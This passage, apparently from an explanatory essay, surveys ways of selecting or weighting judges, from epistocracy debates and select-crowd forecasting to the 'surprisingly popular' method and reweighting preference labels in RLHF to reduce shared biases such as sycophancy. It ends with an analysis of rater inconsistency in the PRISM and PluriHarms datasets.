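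In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund raises what he calls the demographic objection. Educated people may well know more, but they could also be more likely to have some feature that damages their political judgment and outweighs the benefit of education. If the feature is a matter of race, class or sex, a government could correct for it by adjusting the weights, much as enlightened preference voting does. Estlund replies that there might be other damaging features that nobody has identified, and a government couldn't adjust for those.

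Balancing the groups does not change the covariance within each group in the covariance formula. In every income bracket, region and race, the people who do well on tests of political knowledge might also be the ones who trust official institutions most, and this trust might make them too lenient towards those institutions. A simulated electorate could then match the real one on all twenty traits and still be too lenient.

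Brennan can answer that the objection also applies to the existing electorate, because uninformed voters may have hidden biases too, possibly worse ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats equal voting as the unbiased standard. But Estlund's argument is also about legitimacy. He holds that a government may rule people only on grounds that no reasonable point of view would reject, and that it is reasonable to suspect the educated of a hidden bias even without proof. An epistocrat would therefore have to do more than show that the suspicion is unproven.

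The demographic objection suggests only that the shared condition might hold. The re-estimates of Bartels's model make it somewhat more plausible, since they suggest that informed voters differ from less informed people of similar demographics in values as well as knowledge. But they don't show that those values make anyone's judgment worse.

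## Experiments that select the better judges from a group

Surveys show that informed and uninformed voters disagree, but not which of them is right about policy. Forecasts and factual estimates are easier to study because the answer eventually becomes known, and researchers can then measure whether selecting the better judges made the group more accurate.

### Averaging a few top-ranked judges

People choosing among several opinions tend to follow whoever seems most expert, although averaging everyone's opinions usually works better. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early version of a paper they published in 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) tested a compromise now called a select crowd. They ranked judges by past accuracy and took the plain average of the top few.

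The methods were tested on 40 laboratory data sets, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators by professional economists. The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the average individual's error, so lower is better.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
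|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best judge in the previous round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge over the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of the top judges in the previous round | 0.66 (top five) | 0.75 (top three) |
| Average of the top judges over the whole record | 0.56 (top seven) | 0.75 (top six) |

The single best judge did worse than the average of everyone in all four comparisons. Select crowds did better than that average in three of their four comparisons, with errors 11% smaller in the laboratory and 5% smaller among the economists. When the researchers knew only how people had done on one previous laboratory question, no select crowd beat the average of everyone.

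The published version of the study by Mannes and colleagues covers 90 data sets. Olsson and Loveday report in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (2015) that the study's best results came from groups of roughly 5 to 13 judges, which led Mannes and colleagues to recommend using the top five. In an article from the Fuqua School of Business, Soll says that the ten economists with the best record over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and that adding more forecasters made the average worse.

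### Weighting people by what they add to the group

A good record may only mean that someone answered easy questions. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measured each judge's contribution, which is how much the group's score falls without that judge. On a yes-or-no question the score is

score = 100 − 100 × (1 − m)²

where m is the average probability that the group gave to what actually happened. A group that says 50% scores 75.

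Suppose nine people give an event a 40% chance, a tenth gives it 90%, and it happens. The group's average is 45% and its score is 69.8. Without the tenth person the score would be 64.0, so that person contributes +5.8. Each of the others contributes −0.6. Budescu and Chen averaged these contributions over all the questions each judge answered, dropped everyone whose average was negative, and weighted the rest in proportion to their averages.

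They tested the method on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events in politics, business, military affairs and other fields. To limit the role of luck, they calculated contributions only for the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, and they set the weights for each event using only the other events. About 220 of them had positive contributions.

| Method | Average score |
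|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.5 |
| All 420, equal weights | 83.7 |
| Top 220 by individual score, weighted by that score | 80.1 |
| All 420, weighted by individual score | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. Competence weights based on each person's own accuracy did worse than the plain average. Budescu and Chen attribute this to the forecasters' similarity. When nearly everyone is right or nearly everyone is wrong, individual scores hardly distinguish between people, whereas contribution weights identify those who were right when the crowd was wrong.

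In this test, the weights for an event could be based on later events. A stricter test on 90 new events based the weights only on earlier results. The average score still rose from 83.6 to 87.9, and the weighted forecast was better on 71 of the 90 events. Weighting failed on economic questions, where the score fell from 83.7 to 78.6 and there were only about ten positive contributors.

Budescu and Chen then used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For inflation, contribution weights raised the score from 57.9 to 61.0, and an equal-weighted average of the six best contributors reached 62.6. They chose six by trying every group size on the same data, so 62.6 probably overstates the benefit. For economic growth, both the plain and weighted averages did worse than giving every outcome the same probability, perhaps because none of the forecasters had knowledge that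 selection could draw on.

Expertise in one task also often failed to carry over to the other. Although both tasks were economic forecasts for the same region, 41% of the forecasters contributed positively in one and negatively in the other. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran for several years. In slides on this work, Chen notes that the method works best when training or teamwork has given some members of the crowd real expertise.

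### Small groups from a very large crowd

Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested groups much larger than panels of economists, which rarely have more than about 50 members. They could do this because they used an online game in which people manage imaginary soccer teams. Each week a manager names one player as captain, and that player's points count double. The researchers treated each choice as a vote and calculated how many points the most popular captain earned.

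Researchers ranked 61,635 fantasy football managers using only how many earlier seasons each had played and how well they had placed. Over the 2012–13 season, the captains chosen by a vote of all the managers earned about 280 points, compared with 212 for the average manager's own choices. Captains chosen by the top-ranked managers earned more than 300, whether the group had a handful of members or 10,000. Yet 93% of those 10,000 managers earned no more than 300 with their own choices, so the group's higher score came from combining their votes as well as from selecting better managers.

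The improvement of at least 20 points, or 7%, is convincing evidence that past records can identify skill in advance. Its exact size is less certain, since all the groups chose captains for the same 38 weeks and one lucky choice could raise many groups' scores. Giving the better managers extra weight within a group added very little.

Goldstein and colleagues also derive a rule for adding one more judge to a majority vote. If the judges are independent and all votes count equally, the new judge's accuracy should exceed 50% by at least about half as much as the group's average accuracy does. A group whose members are right 70% of the time benefits from a judge who is right 60% of the time, but not from one who is right 59% of the time. The cutoff exists because the new judge gets a full vote. With the log-odds weights described earlier, any judge better than a coin toss would help a little.

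### Why selection sometimes loses

Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey for the second half of 2005. Mannes and colleagues recount that in the next half-year he ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. When a ranking is based on a short record, many of the people at the top were merely lucky.

A longer record reduces the influence of luck but may be out of date. Olsson and Loveday compared selection methods on American and European economic forecasts from 1999 to 2013. Choosing the top few forecasters by their last four quarters reduced the average squared error to 0.84 of the whole panel's, but choosing them by their full history gave 1.01, which is no improvement. In the laboratory data the full record had worked better than the last round, probably because skill at guessing distances is stable, while a forecaster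 who did well before a financial crisis may do badly during one. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, recommend individual weights where judges' accuracy is known and doesn't change over time.

Selection also helps little when judges are about equally good, because the opinions it keeps are little better than the ones it discards. Soll (2013) says that following a single expert can work well when skill varies widely, if one can identify a good judge.

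Correlation between forecasters' errors affects how much accuracy a panel loses when it is cut to a few members. Suppose an organizer cuts a panel from 50 forecasters to five. If all 50 err independently, the five need individual errors 68% smaller than the panel's to match the full average. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, they need errors only 8% smaller, which helps explain why so few economists can do as well as a whole panel. But if the correlation among the chosen five is 0.8, perhaps because they all rely on the same model, while the full panel's stays at 0.5, they need errors 22% smaller.

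Contribution scores don't fully solve this problem because they compare each judge with the original crowd, not with the group that remains after selection. The earlier pool had 60 raters with a bias of −20 and 40 with a bias of +10. Each of the 40 has a positive contribution because they pull the average towards zero, but keeping only those 40 makes the average more biased.

Olsson and Loveday tested a method that starts with everyone, removes the person whose departure most reduces the group's error, then recalculates and repeats until no removal helps. With the 100 raters, it would remove 40 of the 60 low scorers and stop at an average bias of zero. On the economic forecasts, it did best of the ten methods they compared, keeping about ten people on average and reducing squared error to 0.74 of the whole panel's. Contribution weights gave 0.96 and were erratic, while equal weights for the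 positive contributors gave 0.89. These figures come from 30 overlapping sets of forecasts, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that selection usually helped.

All these studies support dropping weak judges more strongly than they support finely weighting the rest. They also suggest keeping more than two or three judges. In another experiment by Mannes and colleagues, students who could pick any number of 11 economists to forecast an interest rate most often picked two. Always averaging the forecasts of the previous period's top two would have given an error of 0.51, compared with 0.48 for all 11 and 0.46 for the top six.

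None of the experiments separated bias from noise, so a smaller error doesn't show that a bias was removed. They also relied on known answers to the same kind of question, which a developer may not have for matters such as tone.

### The surprisingly popular method

When most people are wrong and nobody has a track record, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five independent judges is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. The Santa Fe Institute reports work by Mirta Galesic and colleagues in which five to seven randomly chosen people were likely to do better than larger crowds on either-or decisions. In such cases a smaller crowd is wrong less often, but it still usually picks the wrong answer.

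In *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the correct answer even when most people are wrong. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues argue that ordinary votes favor widely shared, shallow knowledge over specialized knowledge. They also argue that weighting votes by confidence doesn't reliably correct this, since misinformed people can be just as confident as informed people.

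One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Suppose that 65 of 100 people say yes and 35 say no. Those who say yes expect most others to agree, and on average predict that 83% will say yes. Those who say no know about Harrisburg but realize that many people don't, so they predict 69%. The average prediction is

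0.65 × 83% + 0.35 × 69% = 78%

Only 65% said yes, so "no" was more popular than predicted (35% against a predicted 22%). The method selects "no", which is correct.

If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 95% of people would say it was, while in reality it isn't and 65% say it is. People who know both figures but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a share between the two. The average prediction must then be higher than 65%, provided that some people think Philadelphia might be the capital. The wrong answer therefore gets fewer votes than people predict, however large its majority is.

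The method requires an informed minority who know that they are a minority. If the 35 people who say no thought the answer was common knowledge and predicted that only 20% would say yes, the average prediction would drop to 61%. The actual share, 65%, would then exceed the prediction, and the method would select the wrong answer. It also fails if nobody knows the truth. If all 100 people say yes and predict anything less than complete agreement, the method again selects "yes".

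For the Great Wall question, a developer could ask raters which answer is correct and what share of other raters will choose it. This method works well for a misconception, because raters who know that the wall isn't visible from the Moon probably also know that the belief is common. It works less well for a preference for kindness, because raters' predictions then show how well they understand one another's tastes rather than who has better information. If 60% of raters choose the flattering answer because they like it, and raters expect only 50% to do so, the method selects the flattering answer.

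Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. These questions already had answers, and later studies found weaker results for predictions of future events. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies of predictions about football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. The method did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when the researchers applied it to people whose expertise they had tested, so selecting competent judges first still helped.

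The original method can also give too little weight to the best-informed people. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) developed a version that uses people's confidence as well as their answers, and it outperformed the original on 500 problems.

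## Training experiments with reweighted preference data

Selecting better judges can make a group's estimates more accurate, but a developer also needs to know how the selection changes a model trained on the judgments. Several research groups have tested this by training models on reweighted preference data. Their methods differ mainly in how they decide which judgments are reliable, and that choice largely determines which biases they can remove.

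### Weighting choices by their likely bias

In a well-known psychology problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

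Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained models on simulated preference labels, most of which favored answers showing cognitive bias. They used about 29,000 questions from CogBias, a test set covering 29 cognitive biases. For each question, they kept the most biased answer and the least biased one, which they treated as correct. They created four labels per question, three for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

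Their method gives each choice its own β, the parameter that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula:

1. An AI judge compares the two answers in both orders and estimates the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias.
2. The researchers convert this estimate into β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))), where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it.
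3. They fit a reward model to the choices with these values of β.
4. They train a language model with GRPO to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

With the values used for CogBias (k = 30 and θ = 0.4), a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the method works almost like a filter on individual choices.

Before this training, the language model, Mistral-7B, answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with equal weights reduced that to 1.8%, even though a quarter of the labels favored the correct answer. This is a severe case of the amplification by optimization described earlier. Training with the judge's weights raised accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6%, although most of the labels were wrong.

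The judge's weights improved accuracy at every ratio of biased to correct labels the researchers tried, although accuracy with these weights fell as biased labels became more common.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, equal weights | Correct answers, judge's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Another model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after training with the judge's weights. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, did not change significantly.

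### Why these weights worked

Horter and colleagues tested the covariance condition directly by also trying weights that had no relation to bias. Giving every choice a β of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 left accuracy at about 1.7%. With a constant β, the labels still favor the biased answer three to one, and the reward model fits a larger gap in its favor, 11 instead of 1.1 when β is 0.1. Random values of β did no better, since biased choices still had about three-quarters of the total weight.

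Weights that respond to bias can still fail if they depend on the question instead of the chosen answer. In a test on BRU, a smaller dataset of 205 questions about eight biases, weights based on how likely the question was to provoke a bias produced 9.4% correct answers, compared with 9.9% for equal weights and 54.6% for weights based on the chosen answer. The BRU test had only 21 questions, but the difference is large and easy to explain. If all four labels for a question get the same weight, the biased answer still has a three-to-one majority.

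For a single question with those four labels, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its β is more than three times that of each biased choice. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 easily meet this requirement and reduce the biased choices from 75% of the total weight to 14%. But if the judge is nearly undecided and estimates D at 0.42 for the biased choices and 0.38 for the correct one, the weights are 0.35 and 0.65. The correct answer would then get the higher reward if the labels were evenly split, but not against a three-to-one majority. Such cases may explain why the method did worse as the biased majority grew.

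The results for individual biases fit the covariance condition too. The judge for CogBias, the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct, correctly identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs overall, but its accuracy varied widely by bias. On all 21 biases where its accuracy exceeded 85%, reweighting raised the trained model's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over equal weights. On the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most 1 point. A judge with near-chance accuracy produces weights that are almost unrelated to bias, so the covariance is close to zero.

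A judge that is reliably wrong would be worse than one that guesses, because the weights would favor the biased choices. To prevent this, the researchers tested the judge on 20 examples of each bias, all with known answers, and reversed its scores for any bias where it tended to pick the wrong answer. They also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. The method therefore needs some gold questions, but far fewer than the labels it corrects.

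Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates an inaccurate judge. They added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The average difference in β was still larger when the judge was right than when it was wrong, but the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. This is weaker evidence than the results by type of bias, because they recalculated the weights without training new models. A ratio slightly above 1 also doesn't guarantee that correct labels will outweigh more numerous biased ones.

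### Weighting choices instead of people

These results don't show that dropping less competent raters would have worked, because the labels were simulated and not tied to individual raters. If the labels had come from four people who each chose the biased answer on three-quarters of the questions, all four would have been equally competent and equally biased. Weighting the people differently would not have changed the average, but weighting individual choices could still have kept each person's correct judgments and discounted the rest.

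A developer can therefore remove a bias that all raters share if something outside the group can recognize it. It is less clear whether an AI judge could do this for sycophancy. The simulated questions had one correct and one biased answer, and the trained model only had to reply A or B. In an open-ended answer, the judge would have to distinguish flattery from ordinary politeness. The judge also learned from human data, and Horter and colleagues note that language models tend to pick up people's cognitive biases in training.

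They also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model overrides what people say they prefer. They respond that they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, where the laws of probability determine the answer, but it is harder to apply to a choice between a blunt answer and a gentle one.

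A small set of trusted comparisons can replace the judge. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much the reward model's error on the trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more. A label is suspect if the error would rise. This estimate, called an influence function, uses the gradients of the finished reward model, so it doesn't require retraining the model for each label.

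In one experiment, researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of helpfulness judgments and flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor more sycophantic answers. The trusted set contained only 171 comparisons, in which the preferred answer was helpful and not sycophantic. Influence scores identified the flipped labels better than the language model GPT-4o and several methods for detecting unusual data points. The method also found errors already present in the original dataset, where human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong.

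The planted sycophancy affected only about one label in 24, so the experiment tested whether the method could find a rare bias. In principle, the method could also flag a bias present in most labels, because it compares labels with the trusted set rather than with one another.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Most developers don't have a trusted set for every possible bias, but other methods use agreement instead. Two such methods are Huang and colleagues' Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) and Cao and colleagues' Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO). Both can modify direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO minimizes the average of −ln p over the data, where p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the recorded choice.

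RGPO changes both the choice and its weight. It first uses the Dawid–Skene algorithm to infer the most likely true preference for each pair, and discards the pair if that is a tie. For the rest it minimizes

−s × ln p

where s is the training weight described earlier, which is larger if the reliable raters agree. In the main experiments, a unanimous vote gets an s of 0.88 and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

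RE-PO keeps the recorded choice but allows for the possibility that it is wrong. It minimizes

−(w × ln p + (1 − w) × ln(1 − p))

where w is the chance that the choice is correct, estimated from the rater's record and the model's current preferences as described earlier.

Both groups tested their models with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Every model in the table was trained with DPO starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored about 30% before this training.

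| Method | Training data | Ordinary DPO | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO | MultiPref | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | 40.8% | 44.1% |

The improvements are modest but fairly consistent. RGPO also improved most results with two other training methods, although it slightly lowered two scores on Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult questions. RE-PO's largest improvement was 7 points.

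It is less clear whether these gains came from identifying competent people. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each judgment, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the record, from one to six, as a stand-in for the rater, though one position may contain judgments from many people. MultiPref identifies its raters, but its lowest reliability scores mostly reflected a lack of data.

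RGPO's gains seem to come mostly from choosing which pairs to train on. On MultiPref, it treated 29% of pairs as ties and discarded them, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote. Training on the inferred preferences without the agreement weights gave a score of 37.5%, which preserved about 70% of the full improvement. Keeping the agreement weights but removing the inference step gave 35.8%, almost the same as ordinary DPO. Discarding the pairs raters felt least confident about gave 36.1%, so the inference step helped more than a simple confidence filter.

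In RE-PO's main experiments, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual rater, because the datasets based on UltraFeedback have no information about individual annotators. Differences in weight therefore depended only on how well each label fit the model's current preferences. Only the MultiPref experiment estimated reliability separately for each person.

The size of the gain also depends on RE-PO's settings. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO, the method raised the length-corrected score from 28.5% to 35.5% when the assumed initial reliability was 0.9 and the reliability estimate moved a tenth of the way towards each new batch of data. With other settings, the score ranged from 30.1% to 33.4%, a gain of 1.6 to 4.9 points instead of 7.

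### A bias shared by most raters

Neither RGPO nor RE-PO was tested on data in which most raters were known to share a bias. AlpacaEval 2 measures whether an AI judge prefers a model's answers, and its length correction removes only one of the biases the judge might share with the raters. A model that had become more sycophantic could still have scored higher. To check RE-PO's reliability estimates against known values, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added noise to copies of the data. The estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities, but this doesn't show how accurate they would be if raters consistently favoured one kind of answer.

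In the earlier example of five raters, the Dawid–Skene algorithm estimates that the three who always prefer the agreeable answer are the reliable ones. RGPO would then train on the agreeable answers and give them a high weight, because the raters with high estimated reliability would all agree.

RE-PO can increase a shared bias by treating dissent as error. The method assumes that the observed share of choices for an answer is

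q = pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)

where p is the true preference and η is the raters' reliability. Suppose 60% of raters choose the flattering answer, and the estimate of η from the whole dataset is 0.8. Solving for p gives 67%, so the reward gap in favor of flattery rises from 0.41 to 0.69. If the raters' errors were random, this would be the right correction, because it would undo the dilution that random choices cause. But if the 60% comes from a shared taste for flattery, the correction makes the model more biased than the raters.

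The starting model also matters, because RE-PO compares each choice with the model's own preference. If the model already gives the flattering answer a probability of 90%, an honest choice by a rater with η = 0.9 gets a w of only 0.5, while a flattering choice by an equally reliable rater gets 0.99. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned. They started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, and did not observe this failure.

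The same dependence can be useful if the model is less biased than the labels. In two examples from Cao and colleagues, the label ranks a rambling answer full of unrelated text above a short one that does the task. RE-PO estimated the chance that these labels were correct at 3.7% and 1.1%. The model could recognize such errors even if they were common, as long as it did not already prefer rambling answers.

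### Trusting, ignoring or reversing raters

The multi-expert method of Hosseini and colleagues failed when tested with a majority of misleading raters. Each simulated expert has a trust parameter, and a negative value reverses the expert's judgments. Each expert judges different pairs, so the method learns only from how well their judgments fit a shared reward model.

The researchers first tested whether the learned reward pointed in the right direction, with 200 runs for each mixture of four experts.

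| Experts | Runs with the correct direction |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% |

With three adversarial experts, the method learned the opposite of the true reward and reversed the preferences of the one reliable expert. In a larger test with ten experts, it found the correct direction in about 99% of runs where reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. When the two groups were equal in size, it did little better than chance.

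Horter and colleagues also had three misleading judgments for every correct one, yet 67.6% of their model's answers were correct. Their AI judge had information about which choices were biased, whereas the multi-expert method had only the experts' judgments, so it could not detect that the majority was wrong.

A reliable majority isn't always enough either. The method starts with all rewards equal, so the first update gives every expert the same influence and the majority sets the direction. When the researchers started with large random rewards instead, only 36% of the runs with three reliable experts and one adversary ended with the correct direction. The early trust values then depended on which experts happened to agree with the random rewards, and training reinforced those values.

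Reversal can be very effective when most of the experts are reliable. In one simulated task with a robot arm, three experts were reliable and one always gave the opposite of a reliable judgment. With reversal, the trained robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. The best competing method, which looks for individual labels that seem wrong, succeeded about half as often as reversal.

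An adversary can even be more useful than someone who chooses at random, because consistently wrong judgments contain information that random ones lack. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with two reliable experts, two random ones and a fifth who was either adversarial or random. After 500 comparisons, the average score was 533 when the fifth expert was adversarial and 263 when the fifth was random. The gap closed with more data, and each average comes from only five runs.

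Sycophantic raters choose correctly when the user is right and incorrectly when the user is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues tested a similar case, an expert who reversed their judgments a quarter or half of the time and was otherwise reliable. Their method gave this expert a trust value near zero or slightly positive, which reduced the expert's influence instead of correcting the errors. It would probably do the same to a sycophantic rater, losing many good judgments without using the pattern in the bad ones to correct them.

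Methods designed to handle noise can also fail when errors depend on the content of the options. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated errors tied to certain features of a robot's behaviour or to how similar the two options were. In some of these settings, a leading method for handling noisy preferences learned much worse. In most of them, a method with no correction did better.

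A likely reason is that such methods look for labels that disagree with the reward model's predictions. Random errors are hard to predict, so these methods can detect them. But a reward model can learn an error that always follows the same feature, and the correct labels then look like the mistakes. Li and colleagues also found that errors in labels from language models resemble this kind of error, which is a reason for caution about weighting AI judges by agreement.

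### Weighting by how well raters can judge

Reliability can also depend on the question. A rater may know a lot about cooking but little about tax law, and may judge short answers more reliably than long ones. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the Bradley–Terry model for this in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, based on how closely a rater's choice is likely to match the rater's true preference. In tests where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models put more weight on factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

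Horter and colleagues describe this approach as setting β by the difficulty of the judgment, which a developer might estimate from how long a rater takes or from a model's prediction. They criticize it for ignoring which answer the rater chose. In their own experiment, weights based only on the question had no effect, which seems to conflict with the improvement in factual accuracy.

The two results are compatible if the bias varies between questions. Suppose 70 of 100 comparisons are hard, and raters choose a false but agreeable answer on 75% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. The agreeable answer then wins about 56% of the time. Cutting the weight of each hard comparison to a fifth lowers the agreeable answer's weighted share to 31%. A reward model that learns a general preference from all the comparisons would then favor accuracy, and could apply that preference to hard questions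 too.

In the experiment by Horter and colleagues, every question had three biased labels and one correct label, so weighting some questions more than others could not change that proportion. The effect of weighting questions by difficulty therefore depends on the same covariance, measured across questions. This weighting reduces a bias only if the bias is stronger on the questions that receive less weight.

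### What each measure of reliability can detect

The table compares what each method treats as a sign of reliability, which biases that sign can reveal, and which it misses.

| Method | Sign of a reliable judgment | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO | The rater usually agrees with others | A bias held by a minority | A bias held by most raters |
| RE-PO | The choice fits the rater's record and the model's preferences | A bias that the starting model lacks | A bias that the starting model shares |
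| Hosseini and colleagues | The expert's judgments fit the shared reward model | A minority who consistently choose the worse option | A misleading majority, or a bias limited to some comparisons |
| Singhal and colleagues | The rater is likely to be able to judge the question | A bias that is stronger on hard questions | A bias that is as strong on easy questions |
| Horter and colleagues | An AI judge finds no bias in the choice | Any bias that the judge recognizes | A bias that the judge shares or overlooks |
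| Min and colleagues | The label fits a trusted set of comparisons | A bias that the trusted set was built to exclude | A bias that the trusted set contains |

The Great Wall question shows how much the cause of a bias matters. If raters pick the flattering answer because they believe the wall is visible from the Moon, several of these methods could help. An AI judge that knows it isn't could flag the choice, and a developer could give less weight to questions that require knowledge raters often lack.

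If raters know the truth but pick the flattering answer out of kindness, weighting by difficulty would probably make the bias worse, because these raters find the question easy and their choices would get a high weight. Agreement with other raters would also raise their weight if most raters are kind in the same way. A trusted set could still reveal the bias if it contained enough cases where the preferred answer politely corrects the user.

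Such a set may not need to be large. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples of each bias to check their judge, and Min and colleagues used 171 comparisons to find sycophantic labels. But in both experiments, the researchers had chosen the biases themselves, so they knew what kind of examples they needed.

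## What filtering changes in real annotation data

In the training experiments, researchers usually knew which judgments were wrong, so they could check whether reweighting had helped. Real annotation data doesn't include that information, and many of the judgments have no agreed correct answer. Studies of existing data can still show how much a filter changes the result and which errors the raters who would pass it still make.

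### Dropping inconsistent raters

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data contain many such answers, and that a developer can detect them by checking whether a rater judges the same thing the same way twice. They used the datasets PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored language models' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

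One PRISM rater saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user said hello and a model offered help. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different technical terms.

Inconsistent scores do not all come from a few careless raters. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them, so a difference in scores on those four could be correct. On the other three pairs, whose prompts had the same meaning, 71% of the paired scores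 were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

To see how inconsistency affects the overall result, the researchers used a different measure. AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of that rater's scores

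where the random groups are the same size as the theme. A ratio near 0 means that the rater gives similar scores to everything in a theme. A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they do across all prompts.

More consistent raters judged the prompts more harmful. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency ratio and average harm score was −0.65, and the more consistent half scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Because consistency covaries strongly with harm scores, weighting by it is bound to move the average. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the groups.

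Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated majority verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and using a score of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Together these are 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 19%, so the 18.6% may combine the two filters. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped about 11%, which is still a lot for a filter that developers might regard as routine cleaning.

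In these results, the filter changes the verdicts, but as with the earlier pools of 100 raters, we can't tell from the shift alone whether it removes an error or creates one. Ghafouri and colleagues describe inconsistency as biased towards permissive judgments, but the scores would look the same if the consistent raters were too strict.

The ratio may also favor strict raters for reasons unrelated to the quality of their judgment. One rater might judge by topic alone, giving every self-harm prompt a 90 and every privacy prompt a 60. With equally many prompts in each theme, this rater has a ratio of 0 and an average score of 75. Another rater might judge by what each prompt asks for, and in both themes give 90 to requests for harmful instructions and 10 to requests for advice on prevention. If the two kinds of request are equally common, this rater has a ratio of about 1 and an average score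 of 50. The filter would keep the first rater and drop the second, even though the second follows a consistent and arguably better rule. Differences like this could explain some of the correlation of −0.65.

Developers have to measure raters' consistency directly because they can't predict it from background. Age, race, sex, education, income, politics and several psychological factors explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between raters. In the statistical model for PluriHarms, the variance between themes was more than four times the variance between raters (0.036 against 0.008). This suggests that giving less weight to certain kinds of question might help more than giving less weight to certain raters.

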